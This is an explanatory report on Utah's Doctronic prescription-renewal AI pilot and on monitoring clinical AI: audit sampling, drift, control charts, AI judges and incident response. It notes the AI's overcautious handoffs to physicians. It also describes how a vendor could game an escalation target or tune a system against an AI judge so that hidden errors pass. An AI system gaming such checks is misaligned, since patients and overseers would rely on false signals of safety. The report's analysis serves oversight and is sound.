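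The results also look less impressive beside the figure Doctronic promoted at the start. In January, Deseret News (2026) reported the company as saying that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract, a 99.2% figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone visits. That study, whose authors included Doctronic's two founders, did not test renewals. In the pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal recommendations, and with about 85% of all its decisions if handoffs they thought overly cautious count as disagreements. All of these figures, including the 97%, are below the pass mark the state set for Legion.

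Overcaution is a reasonable fault in a new system, and the office's data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, calls it "appropriate and welcome". Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If tuning removed only the 87 unnecessary handoffs, the AI would recommend renewal for 807 of every 1,000 requests instead of 720. But the tuned system might also stop passing on some of the 193 requests that did need a physician. The company would have to test the new version before using the old version's results to justify more autonomy.

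TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who is on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, fears "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received.

There is little evidence yet about whether patients benefit. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor-to-moderate at worst. An outside security test found potential weaknesses to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users. The office had heard favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages, but had left most measures of patient outcomes to later phases. The absence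 of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety because the pilot was small and physicians could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

### The licensing board's two objections

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this assessment patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

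The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. The heads of the division and the AI office wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing and approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They invited the board to review the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

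The reply largely answers the safety objection for phase one, provided the physicians review renewals properly. It is much less convincing for phase two, when physicians would check renewals only afterwards, and for phase three, when no physician would look at most renewals. For those phases, the state relies on the AI's questions to the patient, automatic escalation and the requirement to demonstrate safety before moving on. The pilot is meant to test whether these safeguards are enough.

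The state showed that it had consulted some doctors but did not dispute that it had left out the board, which licenses physicians. Leaving out the board did not by itself make the pilot unsafe, and the board might still have considered the pilot unsafe if it had taken part from the start. Suspending the pilot might have forced a discussion, but there were other ways to give the board a say.

After launch, members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about some drugs on the list. In May the office accepted expert advice to remove one of them, flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Reviewers consulted before launch had recommended removing several drugs, but flecainide stayed on the list. If the office had consulted the boards earlier, they might have caught this before any patient could request the drug.

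Other groups also raised safety concerns. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organisation, wrote to the office in May to support the board's call for suspension. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, and its Utah chapter wrote to urge the board to seek strong safeguards to protect patients, preserve physician oversight and keep any use of AI consistent with medical standards. These concerns apply mainly after phase one. Even a high agreement rate wouldn't resolve them, because it would provide little information about rare but dangerous errors.

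### Renewing drugs without the patient's record

The board's concern about reassessment also depends on what patient information the AI has. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed lisinopril last month, but the patient's health record may also show a high potassium result or a note that a specialist stopped the drug. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain that record.

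The office acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which the pilot covers. But it thought requiring the record would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than ordinary care. Physicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose earlier records they can't see, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

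A strict requirement would also exclude some of the people the service might help most. The office cites one estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It therefore recommended a softer rule, under which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or, failing that, to have a free video or phone appointment. Patients could decline both, and Doctronic would record why.

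The comparison with ordinary care is partly fair, because it would be unreasonable to reject an AI for lacking information that physicians also lack. But an emergency refill is meant to cover a gap, whereas Doctronic could become a patient's usual source of renewals. The pharmacist may also know the patient and can talk to them in person, as the office itself pointed out.

A bigger weakness is the office's claim that the drug list already excludes medicines requiring routine laboratory monitoring. The original list includes lisinopril, metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. In the same memorandum, the office lists kidney tests (for metformin and some blood pressure drugs) and thyroid tests as examples of useful information in a patient's record. The list does leave out some particularly risky drugs, such as lithium, but the AI still has good reason to look for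 blood tests with the drugs that remain.

For some of them, the office proposed extra conditions.

| Drugs | Proposed conditions |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart drugs | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill; send any worrying answer to a physician; require current blood tests and regular physician visits |
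| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew a short course autonomously; require a physician visit by day 60 for long-term prednisone, then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a recent blood test and a physician visit at day 90 |

These conditions are much closer to a proper scope of practice than a list of drug names is. The obvious gap is that the office proposed no blood test for lisinopril. In phase two, a patient who declined to share records or speak to a clinician might therefore get a renewal based on their own answers. If the patient thought last year's potassium test was normal but had never seen the result, the AI might have no way to check.

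The office also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ confirms that the state later removed flecainide and butalbital from the drug list, but its summary of contract changes does not mention the proposed blood tests.

### The pilots since October 2026

By the time of the FAQ, the office and the medical board had a working group that met regularly to discuss pilots. The state had also begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's results, though neither Fierce Healthcare nor the state's slides include any findings from it. Outside evaluators will have to vet the clinical and technical aspects of future proposals before approval. These changes address much of the complaint about consultation, and an independent evaluation could remove the largest weakness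 in the five-month results.

In October, Utah expanded the programme with pilots for prescription refills, new acne prescriptions and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI runs the refill pilot. Nolla Health is allowed to use AI to diagnose mild acne and choose from approved topical treatments. Expect Fitness is allowed to use it to assess patients and provide physical therapy exercises.

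The acne pilot goes further than the refill pilots because no clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. Its treatments are low-risk, but prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey were far more opposed to autonomous new prescriptions than to low-risk renewals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three pilots could eventually operate without human review.

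University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have also signed contracts with the state to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Their participation could help with some of the pilot's weaknesses, because a health system has its own patient records and may learn that a patient later went to hospital when a company that sees the patient only for a renewal might not.

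There is no sign that any pilot has left phase one. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in that phase seven months into its partnership with the state, and the state's FAQ, which covers the October pilots, does not mention any company moving to phase two. Doctronic's original 12 months ended in October 2026. According to the FAQ, any extension is the office's decision and is not automatic. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running.

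The later phases would not count as having meaningful review under the clinical AI law that Utah drafted in November. Nonalgorithmic explains that neither checking a sample of outputs nor checking an output after it has reached the patient qualifies. Systems that work this way could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Doctronic's. Even phase one could fall short if physicians had too many renewals or too little time to judge each one.

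### Was this premature autonomy?

In phase one, physicians approved the renewals before pharmacies received them, so the AI was not given autonomy too early. The physicians questioned about one in eleven of the AI's recommendations, so they were not simply approving everything. The state's announcement was misleading because it called the pilot autonomous at this stage.

The term does fit the original plan for phase two, which would have let the AI start acting alone after 250 patients across nearly 200 drugs, without the licensing board's involvement. The contract set no minimum agreement rate. The state deserves some credit for keeping physicians in the process and changing the plan before the AI began acting alone.

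Supporters could reply that waiting also harms patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These figures are a good reason to improve renewals, but they don't show how many deaths Doctronic's AI would prevent. For example, faster renewals won't help patients who can't afford their medicine. The pilot also has a 24-hour online service already, so the main added benefit of phase two is that patients don't have to wait for a physician's approval.

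Phase two would be easier to justify for lisinopril if the AI had to find a recent potassium result before renewing, and if outside physicians had checked enough lisinopril renewals to rule out an unacceptable rate of serious errors. Statins might be ready sooner. The state's new rule lets groups of medicines advance at different times, but letting individual drugs do so would be safer.

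## Monitoring the system after deployment

Under Utah's original plan, physicians would eventually check only 5–10% of Doctronic's renewals each month, after the orders had gone out. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly physicians could detect from that sample that the AI had got worse, and whether anyone would then act.

Many hospitals don't monitor their AI after implementation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals did in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift.

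Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They take the figure from Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. As its title suggests, that review examined what companies report, so some of the other 91% may have had plans that were not in public documents.

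### A monitoring plan for the renewal service

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses. Each plan sets out which measures to track, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do. A plan for lisinopril renewals at A3 might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
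|---|---|
| Log | For every request: the data the AI used, its decision and confidence, the time, the software version, and any later change by a clinician or pharmacist |
| Outcomes that count | Wrong decisions, graded by possible harm; hospital admissions for high potassium; patients who ran out of tablets |
| Sample | A random 10% of completed requests each month, including refusals and escalations, plus extra cases from small high-risk groups |
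| Checkers | Clinicians who did not handle the request and who decide it themselves before seeing the AI's decision |
| Trigger | Six or more wrong decisions in the month's random sample, or one severe error |
| Authority to act | A named physician who can return lisinopril to A2 the same day |

Logging has to start before anything goes wrong, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards what input the AI received. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that PACS-AI, a platform for running imaging AI, records inputs, outputs, times, the model version and what the clinician did with each result. With a similar log, a hospital that found a fault in one version of the renewal software could list every patient whose request that version had handled.

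Some events should trigger action without statistical analysis. *Policy Cards* (2025) gives a worked example for an AI that sorts patients by urgency. If the AI ever issues a prescription or sorts a patient without having their vital signs, staff start the plan for withdrawing it. A clinical board reviews the logs every 14 days for less urgent problems.

The same example sets a target of 90% for the share of escalations that clinicians judge warranted. That would be a poor target for a new renewal service. Utah's reviewers thought only 69% of Doctronic's handoffs were appropriate, and the state welcomed the caution. A vendor could meet the target by making the AI escalate less often, including in some cases where it should escalate.

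Assigning responsibility for monitoring is harder than setting a threshold, because few people understand both the software and the patients. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) splits monitoring between the developer, which tracks drift and stability, and the hospital, which tracks safety in its own workflow. Even when three people share responsibility, one of them needs to be able to stop the service, since each may otherwise wait for the others to act.

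*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists actions that the people responsible for a system can take, including retraining the model, redesigning an alert, narrowing the system's use and suspending it. For the renewal service, narrowing its use will often be the best first response, because many faults affect only some drugs.

### Inputs, output quality, reliance and outcomes

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor, because software can count them for every request without anyone needing to know the right decision. If the share of lisinopril requests with no potassium result jumped from 3% to 20% overnight, the hospital could investigate the next morning. However, a change in inputs doesn't prove that decisions have got worse. A shift towards younger patients would also change the inputs, and their requests might be easier to decide.

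To monitor output quality, the hospital can track how often the AI renews, refuses and escalates, but it needs the audit sample to find out how many of those decisions were wrong. It can't rely on complaints instead, because a patient may be pleased to get a renewal quickly even if it is unsafe.

Clinicians' reliance on the AI can also change while the software stays the same. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a platform, tested in simulated use at two NHS sites, that tracks how often radiologists and AI agree as a possible sign of automation bias. Rising agreement could mean that clinicians have stopped checking the AI's output or that the AI has improved. Testing clinicians on cases with known answers, as described earlier, can distinguish between these explanations. At A3, the hospital could also count pharmacists' queries. If these fell from 30 a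 month to 5 while the audit kept finding the same number of errors, the pharmacists may have stopped checking.

Patient outcomes are what matter most, but they usually arrive too late to give the first warning.

The hospital should break all four down by patient group, since *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that stable overall accuracy can hide worse performance for some ethnic groups. Small groups should be sampled at a higher rate. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 monthly requests come from patients with kidney disease, and the AI's error rate for them rises from 1% to 10%. The overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.9%. A random 10% sample would include about 20 of these patients and find about two errors among them, which is easy to dismiss as chance.

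If auditors instead checked 100 patients with kidney disease and 100 others, they would find about ten errors in the kidney group rather than one. To estimate the overall error rate, the hospital would have to weight the two groups by their true sizes, because the raw rate in this sample would be 5.5%.

### How performance drifts

Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data drift. A change to the software, which they don't include, can have the same effect on patients.

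| Kind of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The patients or data, while the right decision for any given record stays the same | A nursing home joins the clinics, and more requests come from frail patients who take ten medicines |
| Label shift | How often each decision is the right one, while cases of each type look the same as before | In a heatwave, more patients on lisinopril become dehydrated and need a blood test before renewal |
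| Concept drift | The right decision for a given record | A new guideline requires a potassium test every six months instead of every year |
| Software change | The AI's decision for a given record | The vendor replaces the underlying language model overnight and doesn't tell the hospital |

Counting inputs would reveal the nursing home but not the new guideline, because the records would look the same as they did the month before. Auditors still using last year's criteria would miss the change too. They would pass every outdated renewal, and the error rate would appear stable.

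A hospital can check for silent software updates by keeping a fixed set of past requests with agreed answers and running them through the system every night. If 12 of 300 decisions change between Tuesday and Wednesday, something in the software has probably changed, even if the product's name and screen haven't. A clinician has to review the new decisions, since they may be better than the old ones. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a fixed set can't show how the system handles new kinds of patient. The hospital therefore still needs to check recent cases.

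Hospitals can also cause this kind of change themselves. Duke University Health System runs Scout, an AI tool that searches a patient's record and answers questions about it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire history with one click, mainly to control costs, and replaced it with a two-year window. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand. The change is reasonable for most questions, but a similar limit on the renewal service could hide a dangerous reaction to lisinopril that a doctor recorded only in a note from five years ago.

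### Why outcomes arrive late and can mislead

A patient who receives a 90-day supply of lisinopril today may go to hospital two months from now, perhaps in another city. The clinic might learn of it weeks later or never. If the AI began making 60 wrong decisions a month instead of 20, and useful outcome data took four months to arrive, it would make about 240 wrong decisions in the meantime.

Serious outcomes are also rare. Suppose one wrong decision in 50 leads to a hospital admission. Tripling the errors would then raise admissions from 0.4 to 1.2 a month among 2,000 patients, some of whom would be admitted anyway. Nobody could reliably spot that increase in a quarterly report. Outcome data are still needed to measure how much harm the errors do, but the audit will usually detect a rise in errors much sooner.

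Successful treatment causes a different problem by making an AI's warnings look less accurate than they were. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes this problem. Suppose an AI warns that 100 patients are developing sepsis, and 60 of them are. Clinicians give antibiotics, which stop the illness in 30 of the 60 before it meets the formal definition of sepsis. The records now show sepsis in only 30 of the 100 patients, so 30% of the warnings look correct instead of 60%.

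The AI appears less accurate when clinicians respond well to its warnings, because successful treatment prevents the outcomes it predicted. A hospital might then reduce the number of warnings, or retrain the AI on these records, which would train it to treat the 30 successfully treated patients as having been at low risk.

The same thing can happen with renewals. If the AI escalates a request because the patient's potassium is rising and the physician stops the drug, the next test may be normal and the escalation may look unnecessary. Auditors should therefore judge each decision on the information available at the time. The hospital can also record which treatments followed a warning, but antibiotics don't prove that the patient had sepsis, because a clinician may have given them only in response to the warning.

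### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows how long poor performance can go unnoticed when hospitals rely on a vendor's figures. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

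At the alert threshold studied, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged patients in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, while Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

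The model was also vulnerable to drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% as the pandemic arrived. Some of those patients were severely ill, so not all the extra alerts were mistakes, but nurses had to respond to them during a crisis. A daily count of alerts would have shown the change.

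STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model depend less on whether a clinician had already ordered antibiotics, and urged hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The antibiotic change matters because a model that relies on those orders can look accurate by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a 2024 study of the original model at Michigan, found that its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had begun to act.

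The 2021 figures therefore shouldn't be used to judge the current version. A hospital that tests that version on its own patients needs to decide in advance how early a prediction must come to count.

### What a 10% audit can detect

Suppose clinicians check a random 10% of the example service's 2,000 monthly requests, or 200 cases. On average, they should find two wrong decisions a month at the usual error rate of 1%, and six if the rate rises to 3%.

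The number they find will vary by chance, so the hospital needs an alarm level. If it sounds the alarm at six or more, the probability of a false alarm in any month is about 1.6%, or roughly once in 60 months. When the error rate really is 3%, the probability of an alarm is about 56% a month. The average time to detection is the inverse of that:

1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.8 months

The AI makes about 108 wrong decisions in that time, at 60 a month. It would have made about 36 of them at the old error rate, so the rise accounts for the other 72.

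The table shows what happens if the hospital doubles the sample or if auditors miss half of the errors in front of them.

| Audit | Alarm level | False alarm about once in | Average time to detect the rise | Wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, every error found | 6 | 60 months | 1.8 months | 108 |
| 20%, every error found | 9 | 48 months | 1.2 months | 71 |
| 20%, every error found | 10 | 128 months | 1.3 months | 79 |
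| 10%, half of errors missed | 6 | More than 100 years | 12 months | About 730 |
| 10%, half of errors missed | 4 | 54 months | 2.8 months | 170 |

Doubling the sample prevents about 30 to 40 wrong decisions each time the error rate triples, and with an alarm level of ten it also halves the number of false alarms. At three minutes a case, the larger sample takes clinicians another ten hours every month, even when nothing is wrong. The extra time may be worthwhile just after launch or a major update, and less so in a service that has been stable for two years.

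Careless auditing harms monitoring much more than a small sample does. If auditors miss half of the errors and the alarm stays at six, the hospital takes a year on average to notice that errors have tripled. Lowering the alarm to four restores most of the lost speed. A hospital that set its alarm from its own past audits might choose this lower level without realising why, because its auditors would have been finding only one error a month. It would still believe that the AI was wrong 0.5% of the time. Planting some known errors among the audited cases would show how many the auditors miss.

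These figures assume a sudden rise at the start of a month and an audit at the end of it. Checking cases weekly would help with severe errors, because a clinician could phone the patient sooner.

### Control charts, sequential tests and repeated looks

The rule of six is a simple control chart, a graph of a measure over time with a limit that the measure should rarely cross by chance. Its weakness is that it is applied to each month separately. If auditors found four errors in April, five in May and four in June, the alarm would not go off, although 13 errors in three months is more than twice the expected six.

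A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total instead. For the example service, the hospital could add each month's errors to the total, subtract three, and reset the total to zero if it became negative. The total would be 1 in April, 3 in May and 4 in June. If the alarm were set at 4, the hospital would investigate in June.

This chart would give a false alarm about once in 88 months, less often than the rule of six. It would detect a rise to 3% in about 1.9 months, almost the same as with that rule, and a smaller rise to 2% in 4.2 months instead of 4.7. The improvement is modest but requires only extra arithmetic. A risk-adjusted version also accounts for the mix of patients, so that a month with many kidney patients doesn't set off the alarm by itself.

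A sequential probability-ratio test can check after every case whether an AI's error rate is closer to 3% or 1%. Each wrong decision adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01), or 1.10, to a score, and each right one adds ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99), or −0.02. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real rise, the test signals a problem when the score reaches about 2.89 and accepts the 1% rate when it falls to about −2.25. Three errors in the first 22 cases would be enough to signal a problem, while 111 right decisions in a row from the start would lead the test to accept the 1% rate.

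Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study that applied such tests retrospectively to deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol and to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them. They suggest using both methods to track how often clinicians disagree with an automated check of AI output.

Ordinary statistical tests give too many false alarms when people repeat them. A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for one look at the data, but if a hospital runs the test on new data every month and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The sequential test's 5% rate also covers only one run, so false alarms build up if the hospital restarts the test after every acceptance.

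Watching more measures also produces more false alarms. Four measures for each of five patient groups make 20 charts. Even if each chart gave false alarms as rarely as the rule of six, the hospital would get one about every three months. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may start ignoring the charts, much as nurses tire of unreliable sepsis alerts. The hospital could reserve automatic suspension for a few measures linked to severe harm and treat alarms on the others as reasons to look more closely. Dolin and colleagues also point to methods that limit false alarms across many tests and remain valid however often staff check the data.

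### Getting more from each checked case

Expert checking is the expensive part of an audit, so Dolin and colleagues propose "label-efficient" testing, where a label is the right answer for a case. The hospital first uses unlabelled data to test whether its patients or records have changed. If they have, it spends clinicians' time on a second test of whether the AI has got worse by more than an agreed margin:

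accuracy before − accuracy now > margin

If accuracy was 99% before and the margin is one percentage point, the second test raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that accuracy has fallen below 98%. This avoids reacting to changes too small to matter to patients. Choosing the margin is a clinical decision, and for severe errors it might have to be close to zero.

In active labelling, the hospital asks clinicians to check the cases likely to be most informative, such as those the AI is uncertain about. If the new nursing home patients look different from earlier patients, checking 50 of their requests may reveal more than checking 50 ordinary ones.

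This approach shouldn't replace the random sample. Concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged, so a hospital that waited for them to change would never reach the second test. Choosing cases by the AI's uncertainty would also miss its confident mistakes. A sensible division for the renewal service might be 150 random cases and 50 chosen ones, with separate results for each group.

Dolin and colleagues argue for these methods but do not report using them in a working hospital. They limit their proposal to predictive models and leave out language models, whose free-text output raises further problems.

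### When the output is free text

The software may also write notes for the patient's record. Unlike a prescription renewal decision, which is either right or wrong, a note can be accurate but incomplete. For example, it might correctly report the renewal but leave out that the patient needs another potassium test in two weeks. Ordinary software can check whether the dose in the note matches the dose in the order, but deciding whether the note left out something important takes judgement, and clinicians can't read every note.

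Many developers therefore use an AI judge, a second model that grades the first one's text against written criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that judges detect false additions well but omissions poorly. Across eight designs, judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In an evaluation of AI advice on children's care, judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

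The judge can drift too. In an audit of three commercial AI systems that write up consultations, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that changed those instructions halfway through the year might think its notes had suddenly become much worse. Hospitals should record the judge's exact version and instructions, and regularly test the judge on notes that clinicians have graded.

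Clinicians also need to read a random sample of the notes that the judge passed, because if they read only the rejected notes, they would miss every bad note that it passed. Suppose the judge passes 1,900 of a month's 2,000 notes, and clinicians find two bad notes in a random sample of 100 from the 1,900. That suggests the judge passed about 38 bad notes, although the true number could be from about 5 to more than 130.

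Using the judge's scores to improve the system makes independent review more important. A vendor that tries 50 versions of the system's instructions and keeps the highest-scoring one may be selecting for errors the judge can't detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version with the old one on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version they are reading.

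Language models may also have the same weakness in many different tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes monitoring by capability, such as summarising, instead of treating every use separately. An error at Duke shows the advantage. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task noticed that Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only people who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not calculate doses, first in that task and eventually in the instructions that govern all of Scout's answers.

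### Monitoring programmes at Stanford and Duke

Stanford's ChatEHR has one of the best-documented monitoring programmes. It lets staff ask questions about a patient's record and runs fixed tasks, such as finding patients who may need hospice care. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that each fixed task has a set of cases with answers agreed by clinicians. Stanford reruns the task on these cases whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the underlying model. It also periodically extracts some of the same patients' records again, which can reveal changes in the data the AI receives.

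Open-ended questions are harder to monitor because nobody can write the answers in advance. Stanford took a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025 and checked the claims in 719 summaries against the patients' records. The summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. The average in the pilot that summer was 2.49, so quality had changed little.

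Users' feedback was more favourable. About 73% of ratings of patient history summaries were positive, but only about 5% of users gave any feedback. Some of the unsupported claims were probably trivial, and the analysis did not grade them by harm. Still, a hospital that relied on thumbs-up ratings could easily miss errors that a check against the record would find.

An automated check of the claims in a summary can't detect what the summary left out. Physicians who gave feedback on 100 discharge summaries from another Stanford tool reported omissions most often, in 25% of summaries, followed by inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2% (Stanford University, 2026).

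At Duke, 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks in 11 months. Besides the dose problem, staff found a rare fault in which part of the system could fail midway and leave Scout to answer without supporting evidence. They moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every new release. People testing the system found both faults, which suggests that a dashboard is a poor substitute for clinicians and engineers who look for problems.

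Duke also requires more evidence as more people use a saved instruction. For a group of up to about five users, more than 85% of the results must be accurate, complete and relevant in at least five patient cases. With exactly five cases, all five must meet that standard, but an instruction that fails one time in five would still pass the test about a third of the time. That risk is acceptable only because a clinician checks each answer. Of 752 saved instructions, two had completed the review for use across the health system.

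Neither programme has shown that monitoring reduces harm to patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that the strongest evidence on live monitoring comes from a few studies, mostly in high-income countries and weighted towards radiology.

The cost of monitoring is also unclear. Stanford spends about $1,500 a month on running the language models behind ChatEHR's question-and-answer tool, and Duke's estimated bill for Scout's models was $130,898 over the 11 months. These figures leave out the staff who review cases, maintain the tests and investigate alarms. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* found better evidence that this continuing work exists than of its cost.

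For the example service, checking 200 renewals for three minutes each would cost roughly $1,200 a month at the $120 an hour that Shah and colleagues use for a physician's time, compared with $12,000 for reviewing all 2,000. Besides the audit, the hospital would have to pay for the data scientist and IT professional, and keep enough clinicians available to take the requests back if the alarm sounded.

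## Reporting harm, suspending the system and assigning responsibility

One injured patient may reveal a fault before an audit finds enough errors to trigger an alarm. Suppose that on a Monday an emergency department phones the clinics in the example about a 71-year-old woman with an abnormal heart rhythm and a dangerously high potassium level of 6.8. The renewal service, working at A3, ordered more lisinopril for her 12 days ago, although a test two weeks before the order had shown a level of 5.9. The laboratory changed the format of its results a month ago, and since then the software has treated results it can't read as if they were normal.

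### The first day

The first priority is the patient's safety. Emergency department staff need to know that she takes lisinopril so that they can stop it, and the clinic should cancel any refills left at the pharmacy.

An authorized physician then stops the service from renewing any drug that requires a potassium test. Nobody has proved yet that the software was at fault, but waiting for proof would be a mistake because the service would keep handling requests for these drugs. If they account for 400 of the 2,000 monthly requests, it would handle about 19 every working day.

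Staff also need to save a copy of the log entry for her request. Rerunning the request may not reproduce the original output, because the vendor may have updated the software and a language model can give different answers to the same input. The clinic should ask the vendor in writing to keep its own logs.

The next job is to find other patients at risk. Suppose the log shows that the AI renewed one of these drugs without a readable potassium result in 60 cases over the past month. Clinicians look up all 60 in the laboratory's own system. Apart from the woman in hospital, 51 patients are fine, five have high potassium and three have had no recent test. Somebody phones the last eight that afternoon.

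That leaves 340 renewals in which the AI apparently did read a result. Even if a check of a random 60 found no errors, about 15 patients among the 340 could still be at risk. Checking all 340 would take 17 hours at three minutes each, which is worth doing when the error could cause cardiac arrest.

A clinic can act faster if it has already decided who may do what. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, told a November conference that health systems should decide who has the authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the system at once, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. In the example service, any pharmacist or clinician might cancel an order, and the physician on call might suspend a drug. Restarting could require approval from a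 senior physician who had no part in buying the software. Drills would show whether the person on call at the weekend knows how to switch the system off.

### How much to switch off

The clinic should stop every function that depends on the part that failed.

| What went wrong | What to stop |
|---|---|
| The software misread potassium results | Renewals of every drug that requires a potassium test |
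| Someone put lithium on the permitted list by mistake | Lithium renewals, and any other recent additions until someone has checked them |
| The software read another patient's record | The whole service |
| The log stopped recording | The whole service, because nobody could trace the patients affected by a fault |
| Nobody knows | The whole service, until staff can rule out a shared cause |

Moving the affected drugs from A3 to A2 wouldn't help here if the reviewer's screen also showed unreadable results as normal. Reviewers would then have to open the laboratory's own system for each request.

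Suspending the system only for the potassium drugs gives clinicians about an hour of extra work each working day, while suspending the whole service gives them nearly five hours. While the service is off, staff can sort requests by how many tablets each patient has left. If a patient is about to run out and has no recent test, a clinician might check for warning signs, then authorise a few days' supply and arrange a blood test. The website also needs to stop promising quick renewals, or patients will wait for a quick answer that won't come.

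### Investigating, telling people and restarting

AHRQ advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their incident reports and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying output. A useful definition would include errors that someone caught in time. Otherwise, the five patients with high potassium who came to no harm would not appear in the records.

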